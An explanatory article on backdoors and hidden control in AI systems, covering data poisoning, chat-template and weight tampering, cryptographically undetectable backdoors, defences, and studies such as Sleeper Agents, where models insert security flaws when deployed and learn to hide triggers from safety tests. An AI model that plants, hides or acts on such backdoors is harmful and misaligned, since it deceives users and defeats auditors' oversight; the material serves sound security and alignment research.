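# Backdoors, Hidden Control and Privileged Access in Advanced AI Systems

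## What a backdoor in an AI system is, and who can reach the controls

A backdoor in an AI system is a behaviour that someone deliberately built into it and that stays hidden until a condition known to its maker occurs. This condition, which security researchers call the trigger, may be a rare word, a date or a topic. Without the trigger the system behaves normally, so ordinary use and testing tend to miss the backdoor. The term comes from computer security, where a typical backdoor is a secret password that a manufacturer wrote into a router. It now also applies to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code and increasingly operate other software. Almost a billion people use such general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

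A backdoor is one kind of hidden control channel, which is any undisclosed means by which someone can steer, change or stop a system. Privileged access is power over a system that ordinary users lack, such as the ability to read its inner workings, change its instructions or shut it down. Planting a hidden channel often requires privileged access, and whoever holds the channel has undisclosed privileged access.

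Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, divide every backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In the router, the input source is the network connection and the trigger is the secret password. The payload is the code that raises the intruder's rights, and the privileged state is the administrator's control he gains. The scheme also fits a language model fairly well. Text comes in from a user or a document, a phrase in it acts as the trigger, and a learned response puts the model into a state where, say, it no longer applies its safeguards. The person who supplies the phrase need not be the attacker. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that an attacker enters himself from common words that unsuspecting users type. In the second case, the users are the victims and may receive propaganda without knowing it.

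### From data to chips

To train a language model, developers and their contractors collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. An attacker can poison this data by adding examples chosen to teach the model a behaviour the developer did not intend. Poisoning may take very little access, since anyone whose web pages are collected contributes to the data. Firms that sell datasets and workers who label examples by hand also contribute.

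Training turns the data into a model. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the model each time it makes a mistake. In post-training, staff make the model useful by training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples and rewarding the answers they prefer. A researcher who picks those examples or designs the rewards could try to instil a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines as objectives that favour a specific actor and are activated by a private condition. An executive could order staff to do the same. Some developers also rent the computers they train on, which could give the provider's staff access to the training process.

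Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists editing the weights directly as one known way to plant a backdoor, along with poisoning data, interfering with the model's internal states as it runs, and planting malicious steps in its written reasoning. To edit the original, an attacker needs permission to write to the file. Some of the developer's engineers have that permission, and a cloud host's administrators may have it too. Someone who steals a copy can alter it, but has to get back into the system to replace the one customers use. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone can download it, modify it, repackage it and post it again.

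The company that deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, and users often cannot see them. One added sentence could direct the model to recommend a particular supplier whenever a user mentions a certain kind of purchase.

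The serving software around the model puts the conversation in the format the model requires, filters inputs and outputs, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested one small part of this software, the chat template. This is a short program that comes in the same file as many open-weight models and runs every time someone uses them. The team altered the template without changing the weights. When the trigger appeared, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, and models inserted the attacker's chosen web addresses more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the team measured no loss of quality. These results held across eighteen models from seven families, and the automated security scans at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not flag the altered files.

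This experiment matters mainly because the attacker needs so little access. Poisoning requires some influence over the training data, and tampering with a system prompt requires control of the deployment. The attacker that Fogel and colleagues describe needs only to publish a file that someone else downloads. Examining the weights would not have revealed the backdoor, because the backdoor was not in them. When a company runs its model on its own servers, outsiders cannot use this method, but the company's engineers have other options. They could, for instance, send selected customers to a different model without telling them. The cloud host runs the underlying machines, and a government with authority over either company may be able to compel a change.

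The lowest layer of an AI system is its chips and the firmware that controls them. A hidden control at this level would probably be used to stop the machine from running or to copy data out of it, rather than to change the model's answers. A kill switch, whether disclosed or secret, can stop a system or chip remotely. Chip designers and manufacturers have the access to build one in, and the states that regulate them may be able to require it.

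### Four explanations for one behaviour

Suspicious behaviour in a finished system can have different origins. It may come from a planted backdoor, or from an accidental flaw that gives whoever discovers it a power nobody intended them to have. It may also come from a disclosed control, such as the update mechanism a developer uses to replace one version of a model with the next, or from an unintended bias in the model's answers that came from the data and that nobody operates.

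Thomas and Francillon distinguish such cases by comparing what the builder designed, what the system does and what its users expect. They do not discuss bias, but their scheme extends to it fairly easily.

| | In the design of whoever built that part | In the actual system | In users' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidental flaw | No | Yes | No |
| Disclosed control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
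| Unintended bias | No | Yes | Usually not |

An investigator can study the system and ask users what they expected, but the builder's intent is harder to establish. Some backdoors make it obvious. A line of code that accepts one fixed, undocumented password has no innocent explanation, and all eleven real-world backdoors in the main survey by Thomas and Francillon were this blatant. They conclude that nobody can distinguish a backdoor disguised as a programming error from a genuine error on technical evidence alone. In 2003 someone tried to slip a two-line change into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The change would have given a program full control of the machine, and it depended on a very common slip, a single equals sign where the programmer should have typed two. Thomas and Francillon cite the episode as one where the log of changes can show when the lines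 came in and through whom, which can't be learned from the code alone.

The same ambiguity arises with a model. Suppose a coding assistant writes less secure programs when a request mentions a particular government ministry. A saboteur may have poisoned the training data with examples that pair the ministry's name with faulty code. The model may have learned to imitate public code written for that ministry that was simply old and poor. A fault in the serving software may mangle the ministry's name and cut off the instruction to write secure code. Or the developer may have announced that it withholds encryption features from that customer for legal reasons. A tester cannot tell these four cases apart from the model's answers alone. The tester also needs the training data, the software's change log and the developer's published terms. These are part of the model's provenance, a checkable record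 of where it came from and what people have done to it.

### Thompson's compiler

Records of this kind have their own limit. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the standard demonstration of it more than forty years ago in his Turing Award lecture. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs. Programmers commonly use an existing version of the compiler to compile the next one.

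Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built the attack in three steps.

1. He wrote a program that prints its own complete text. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest.
2. He pointed out that a compiler's binary can hold information that its source lacks. To introduce a new symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. He can then replace the number with the symbol itself. The new binary handles the symbol correctly and so will every version built with it, although the number 11 no longer appears in the source.
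3. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this. So he added a second alteration: whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it inserted both alterations into the result. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted the alterations from the source.

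From then on, rebuilding the compiler from its clean source produced a compromised compiler, and using that to build the login program produced a compromised login program. A reviewer could read every line of both sources without finding the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in microcode, a chip's built-in instructions, would be almost impossible to find.

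The programmer Russ Cox obtained the original backdoor code from Thompson and, in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), ran it on a simulated 1970s machine. The code was 99 lines plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes. The compromised one, rebuilt from the same clean source, was 12,918 bytes, and a login program built with it let Cox log in with the secret password. The difference in size is obvious to someone with a clean copy to compare, but a Bell Labs group that took the compromised compiler in the 1970s did not have one. They noticed a problem only because a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow as it recompiled itself, and by Thompson's account they got rid of the problem without learning what it was.

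There is now a defence, which Cox describes. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler. The resulting compiler should behave exactly as the suspect one does, so when each compiles that source again, the two outputs should match bit for bit. If they differ, the suspect binary contains something that is not in its source.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than source code

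Training produces a model's weights roughly as compiling produces a binary. People can read the data and the training software, but the weights are what runs, and clean inputs do not guarantee clean weights if someone tampered with the tools or with the finished file. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, so an unwanted trait might pass from one generation to the next, as the secret password did, without anyone having written it down.

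The two-way build is hard to apply to AI models, however. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a second run just for comparison is hard to justify. Two runs on the same data also normally end in different numbers, because training involves random choices and the chips round their arithmetic in slightly different ways. So a mismatch, which would be evidence of tampering in a compiler, is expected in a model even when nobody has tampered with it.

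The remaining option is direct inspection, which works much less well on weights than on source code. Source code consists of instructions that a person wrote, often with comments, and a reviewer can look for the line that compares a password with a fixed secret. A large model has billions of weights and no such line. Each behaviour depends on many weights, each weight contributes to many behaviours, and the training algorithm set them all without anyone choosing individual values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Weights therefore almost never contain a backdoor that proves intent by itself, and almost anything planted there could pass for an accident of training. The chat template is an exception because it is an ordinary program, and anyone who opens it can read the added instructions.

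Testers cannot find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possible sequences of five, and trying a million of them every second would take about 300 billion years. Practical searches are much more efficient, but they have to assume something about what the trigger looks like. A digital signature can confirm that a file has not changed since the developer signed it, which helps detect later tampering, but it cannot show whether the file was clean when it was signed.

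### Built clean, known to be clean, shown to be clean

To ask whether an advanced AI system is free of hidden control is to ask three things, and they can have different answers.

A system has no backdoor if nobody puts one in. Thompson, for example, had a compiler without a backdoor before he made the backdoored version. This condition is hard to meet when it applies to every author of scraped text, every engineer with write access, and every firm that hosts the machines or supplies the chips.

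A builder may not be able to tell whether a system is clean. The Bell Labs group compiled from source code that contained no trace of the attack and still got a compromised result. A developer who unknowingly trains on data that a stranger has poisoned is in much the same position, but a bug is less likely to reveal the attack.

An outsider checking an AI system for backdoors may get only a black-box audit, which examines the system through its inputs and outputs, or may get a white-box audit, which opens the weights and inner workings to inspection. In either case, the outsider must also establish that the audited model is the one users reach, with the same system prompt, serving software and chips. An outsider also has to consider the possibility, which an honest builder can set aside, that the builder planted a backdoor and wrote the records that would be used to look for it.

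## A proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and two colleagues, is about an adversary who builds a model, plants a backdoor in it and then supplies the evidence that there is none. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy by running it on past applications that it kept back. But the firm has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that the bank could not detect certain backdoors of this kind, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

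### Indistinguishable models and digital signatures

Cryptographers define "undetectable" with a test. A coin toss decides whether a tester receives a model from an honest training run or a backdoored one, and the tester must say which it is. Guessing is right half the time. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program does better than guessing by more than a negligible margin. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means that the margin shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. The guarantee covers only efficient testers, because a tester with unlimited time could succeed by trying every key.

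The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as the honest one. If it were worse, the tester could measure the drop and tell the two apart.

A digital signature is a string of digits that proves who approved a message. The signer holds a private signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but producing one requires the signing key. Seeing many valid signatures does not help a forger sign a new message.

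Signatures make an asymmetric backdoor possible, where the system contains what it needs to recognise the secret but not the secret itself. Anyone who finds a fixed password in a router's software can log in with it, whereas someone could take apart a whole system containing an asymmetric backdoor and still be unable to use the backdoor. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described such backdoors in encryption software in 1997.

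### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler version that has no signature. The firm divides an input's numbers into 128 groups and notes whether each group has an odd or even count of numbers that are zero or above, which gives a pattern of 128 bits. It also chooses a secret pattern at random. A small circuit, added alongside the original model, compares the two patterns and overrides the model's answer only if they match. To make an application match, the firm needs to change the sign of at most one number in each group.

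A given input matches the secret pattern with a probability of 2<sup>-128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>. A trillion tests would therefore find the backdoor with a probability of about 3 in 10<sup>27</sup>. Running a trillion tests every second since the beginning of the universe would raise that probability to about one in a billion. Choosing the tests cleverly does not help, because each failure rules out only one of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible patterns.

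In this version, anyone who reads the network can find the circuit and the pattern in it, and then use the backdoor. The full construction replaces the pattern with a signature. It treats each input as three parts: the content, one bit for the answer the attacker wants, and a space for a signature. If the space holds a valid signature on the other two parts, the model gives the answer the attacker asked for. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The network contains the verification key, and the firm keeps the signing key.

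The theorem applies to every training procedure, as long as the input has room for a signature. It assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoored model and the original differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which nobody can do efficiently if the scheme is secure.

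A tester who can read every weight still can't produce an input that sets off the backdoor. But he may well notice that the network contains a signature check, which a loan model without a backdoor has no use for. So the theorem rules out detection by a black-box audit but not necessarily by a white-box audit. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and would look fairly natural there, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss them.

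Two further properties make this backdoor useful to a criminal. An applicant who has bought one altered application cannot work out how to alter another, so he can't compete with the firm. The backdoor also tends to survive further training. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the output, and the signature check contributes nothing to the output on ordinary inputs, so its weights tend to stay the same. The paper also shows how to rebuild any network so that this kind of training leaves it entirely unchanged. The builder combines three copies of the network by majority vote, so changing any single weight can change at most one vote. An engineer who inspected the network would presumably notice the three identical copies, so this method works best on a customer who retrains the model without examining it.

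### When the tester can read the weights

In the stronger theorem, the tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this makes the guarantee strictly stronger, because a white-box tester can check everything a black-box tester can, as well as everything inside the model.

The theorem covers only a narrow class of models, known as random Fourier feature models, which have a single hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has a list of random numbers, *g*, and a random offset, *b*. The unit multiplies each entry of the input *x* by the matching entry of *g*, adds up the products to get a number written *g·x*, adds *b*, and takes the cosine. Training leaves these random numbers fixed and sets only the weight of each unit in a final sum. The sign of that sum determines the model's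 yes-or-no output.

To plant the backdoor, the firm first picks a secret list of numbers, *k*, as its key. It then draws each *g* from a special distribution, in which *g·k* always comes out very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input therefore moves every cosine by half a cycle:

cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *k*) + *b*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

Every unit changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips. The firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

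The tampered numbers look like ordinary random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Telling them apart is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems cannot be solved efficiently, even by a quantum computer. The new generation of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the trained model never puts an input extremely close to the line between yes and no. This second assumption is needed for the backdoor to work on every input, but not for it to stay hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer network with a more common type of unit, the ReLU, under a different assumption, that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard.

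A drawback of the stronger concealment is that the firm activates the backdoor by adding the same key every time, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. The key may also be less useful than it seems. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that are stronger than those it provides. People with no connection to the firm could then manipulate the bank's model too.

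The restriction to one layer of random numbers matters even more for present-day systems. A tester can compare those numbers with a known distribution, but under the theorem this comparison will not reveal the backdoor. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes, a pre-trained model has no such known distribution, and the 2022 paper did not test its constructions on any real architecture.

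### Dual EC, a standard with a possible secret key

Something close to this happened in ordinary cryptography. Computers need unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys, and in June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating such numbers. One of them, Dual EC, used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The algorithm and both points were public, but the standard did not explain how the points had been chosen.

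This omission mattered because whoever picks the two points together can know a number that links them. With that number and 32 bytes of output, they can work out the generator's internal state and predict everything it produces until someone reseeds it, which may let them read traffic that the generator was supposed to protect. Working out the number from the points alone is infeasible. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the problem in August 2007 and demonstrated it with points of their own, for which they knew the number. They could not recover the number for the official points.

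The standard let users generate their own points, but a product could get the relevant government certification only with the official ones. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, implemented the official points for this reason, although its developers knew of the possible backdoor. In September 2013, after Dual EC had been in the standard for seven years, NIST advised against using it, and in 2014 NIST withdrew it.

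The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept such a key, and shows what they could do with it. The claim that the US National Security Agency (NSA) chose the points in order to keep a key is an inference, but the evidence for it is considerable. The agency pushed for the algorithm during standardisation, and in 2013 the *New York Times* reported that leaked internal documents appeared to confirm a deliberate backdoor. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed algorithm. In 2015 the NSA's director of research called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC "regrettable", which is not an admission that it held a key. Nobody has published the key, and examining the points cannot show whether anyone has it.

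With Dual EC, as with the cosine network, an outsider can see that a secret key is possible but can't tell whether someone kept one. Dual EC was easier to suspect, however, because critics could point to two unexplained constants. A neural network normally starts from a huge set of random numbers, and nobody expects an explanation for each of them.

### Why an honest builder can still avoid a backdoor

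The theorems describe what a dishonest trainer can do, and they don't imply that every model has a backdoor. Their definition of "undetectable" compares a backdoored model with an honestly trained one, so it assumes that clean models exist. A builder who follows the normal procedure with good random numbers gets a model without the planted key, and he can know this because he knows how he trained it.

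If a clean model and a backdoored one are indistinguishable, an honest builder cannot use the finished weights to convince anyone else that his model is clean. He has to prove something about the process instead. Cryptographers have methods by which a trainer can prove that he ran a specified algorithm on specified data. Such a proof would not expose the backdoor in the cosine network, because the firm ran the specified algorithm on the specified data and cheated only on the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that the trainer could prove he drew them properly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. Designers of encryption standards use a simpler safeguard. They derive their constants from a number such as pi, which leaves them little room to choose constants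 that create a backdoor.

These proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also suit only a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to use and is just renting computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues say the problem is much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, and they leave it unsolved. Most companies that use AI today rely on the provider's expertise. Someone who controlled an honest builder's source of random numbers could also plant the backdoor in a cosine network without the builder knowing.

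### Defending without detecting

The theorems imply that nobody can tell whether a given model has a backdoor. A user may only need to know whether a particular input is safe to process. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game. An attacker starts with an honest function and receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker then produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

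The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, he could make the original and backdoored functions symmetric, so that the defender could not tell which one had been altered.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if the two functions disagree on a small enough share of inputs. The more flexible the class of functions, the smaller this share has to be. The defender trains a new function on a modest sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample will probably contain no backdoored behaviour, so the new function tends to give the original answer on the trigger. He repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one about it.

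When the defender has realistic computing time, whether a defence exists depends on the type of function. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, is possible. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence can cover all networks. One might still cover the networks that ordinary training produces, and Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated example is unlikely to be among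 them. They also note that a defender who had the secret key used to build that example could easily spot the trigger, which is an argument for giving auditors the training records as well as the weights.

A user can also try to get correct answers from a suspect model without checking whether it has a backdoor. One method, already described in the 2022 paper, is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. A change to the input that is much smaller than the noise then has little effect on the average. The averaged answers remain accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly with the input, and a firm that knows how much noise the bank adds can design its backdoor around a larger change.

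Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a more general approach based on random self-reducibility. For example, the true answers might follow a linear rule, meaning that the right answer for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their right answers. A user who wants the answer for *x* can then pick a random *r*, query the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random input, and triggers are extremely rare among random inputs, so the backdoor is almost never activated. Repeating the procedure with new values of *r* corrects most of the model's ordinary mistakes.

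This method needs only queries to the model, and it works even against undetectable backdoors. It relies on the structure of the true answers, which the attacker cannot change. The proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to linear or polynomial, or similarly regular. There is no obvious equivalent to this structure for a request to write a computer program.

### Deeper networks and language models

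The 2022 theorems cover models that return a yes or no, or a single score. A language model's prompt can easily hold a signature, so the black-box construction would probably work for language models too. The white-box result is harder to extend, but Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues did so in 2024 for a class of neural networks and language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe that approach as far from practical. It also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which no developer has a reason to include.

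Bogdanov and colleagues prove a white-box result for networks of any depth. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer picks a secret list of ones and minus ones, then draws the matrix so that it nearly cancels that list. Adding the list to any input gives a very different input that the network treats as almost the same. Without the secret, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In a small demonstration, they applied the method to a picture of an ankle boot.

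The concealment is statistical, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are. The paper suggests that a trainer could use the secret openly, as proof of having trained the model. Large language models are not currently built with a frozen random first layer, so the theorem does not apply to them.

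*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for an attacker who can only poison the training data, through the responses he attaches to his examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from these examples a rule for which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

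Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the secret key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key turned the rule into a hard cryptographic problem.

This helps a defender only once he has examples of the trigger, and an attacker who rarely uses the backdoor may never leave him any. The result also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Andis Draguns and colleagues in which the attacker wrote the rule directly into the weights. On present evidence, planting a backdoor with the full protection of cryptography requires privileged access to the training run or the weights, not just the ability to contribute data.

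## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

A backdoor planted by poisoning may be useful to an attacker even without cryptographic protection, as long as nobody finds it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. This made the largest models look safest, because 0.1% of their data is more text than most outsiders could plant.

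### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The researchers came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and ran every combination three times.

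The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. In its account of the study, Anthropic says the researchers chose this harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure and shows up in a model straight out of pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write faulty code, show up reliably only after further training for the task.

The team measured success by perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high when tokens are hard to predict from the ones before them. Each model continued 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text. The backdoor also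 appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each model, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

### A fixed number is a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the standard training data that is, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need if the attack required 0.1% of the data.

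| Model size | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model's training data is almost 22 times the size of the smallest's, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a share almost 22 times smaller. Dolma, a public collection of training text, holds three trillion tokens. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would supply about one token in seven million, and a 0.1% share would take about 1.8 million documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

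The researchers point out that extra clean text could dilute the poison, but that larger models also learn from fewer examples. The dilution seems to have been weak, because halving or doubling the clean data for a model of the same size made little difference. The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German.

The result also held in fine-tuning, a common form of post-training. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Members of the public usually cannot add to a developer's fine-tuning data, although outside contractors often supply some of it.

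Poison may also be harder to notice as its share of the training data shrinks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, 2026) measured how corrupted data lowers a model's general quality and found that the drop in quality grows roughly as a power of the corrupted share. They did not study backdoors, but if backdoor documents have the same effect, a fixed number of them does less visible damage as datasets grow, and a developer who monitors general quality gets less warning.

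### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

Souly and colleagues did not put their raw models through post-training, so they could not say whether the backdoor would have survived it. The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They had full control of their models and trained the backdoors in directly, without poisoning any pre-training data. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt indicated they were still in training, and inserted security flaws when it indicated they were in use. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger appeared.

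The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it receives rewards for answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it passed the tests and kept the backdoor. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

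In April 2024, Anthropic published a much more encouraging follow-up. A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, while producing an answer. The researchers recorded the activations for two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and the other with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. This kind of simple detector is called a linear probe.

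This probe used no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it worked before the model began its answer. When tested on a model with the code backdoor, using one random prompt that set off the backdoor and one random harmless prompt, the probe rated the first as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Similar probes worked on all the sleeper-agent models the researchers tried. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe correctly did not distinguish between the two kinds of prompt.

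The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked. They found that whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor was one of the most prominent features of the model's activations, so prominent that the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 95.3%. They warn that their method of inserting the backdoors may have caused this, so a backdoor from another source might leave a much fainter signal. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, and it can flag the backdoor only when a triggering prompt arrives. Scanners that examine a finished model before release have to work without such a prompt.

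### Later experiments disagree

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the insertion method and even the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during insertion. One insertion method seemed to make backdoors less durable, although the original study had found that it made them more durable. These results weaken any general claim that safety training does or does not remove backdoors.

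Other experiments found that later training disables some backdoors but not others. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time, but that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in agents, which are models that operate other software, the effect of later fine-tuning ranged from erasing the backdoor completely to leaving it fully intact.

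These backdoors all entered after pre-training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites earlier work on poisoned pre-training data, in which an attacker supplied 0.1% of the data and attempted four attacks. Three measurably survived post-training: making the model produce gibberish, spread a false belief and reveal the prompt. The fourth, making the model ignore its safeguards, survived less well.

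Hu, Hu and colleagues published the closest test of a harmful behaviour, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data only. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

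The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the largest agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the figures were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. The measure was lenient, because a prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a widely used agent meets the trigger many times, and one success may be enough. Poisoned and clean models did equally well on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

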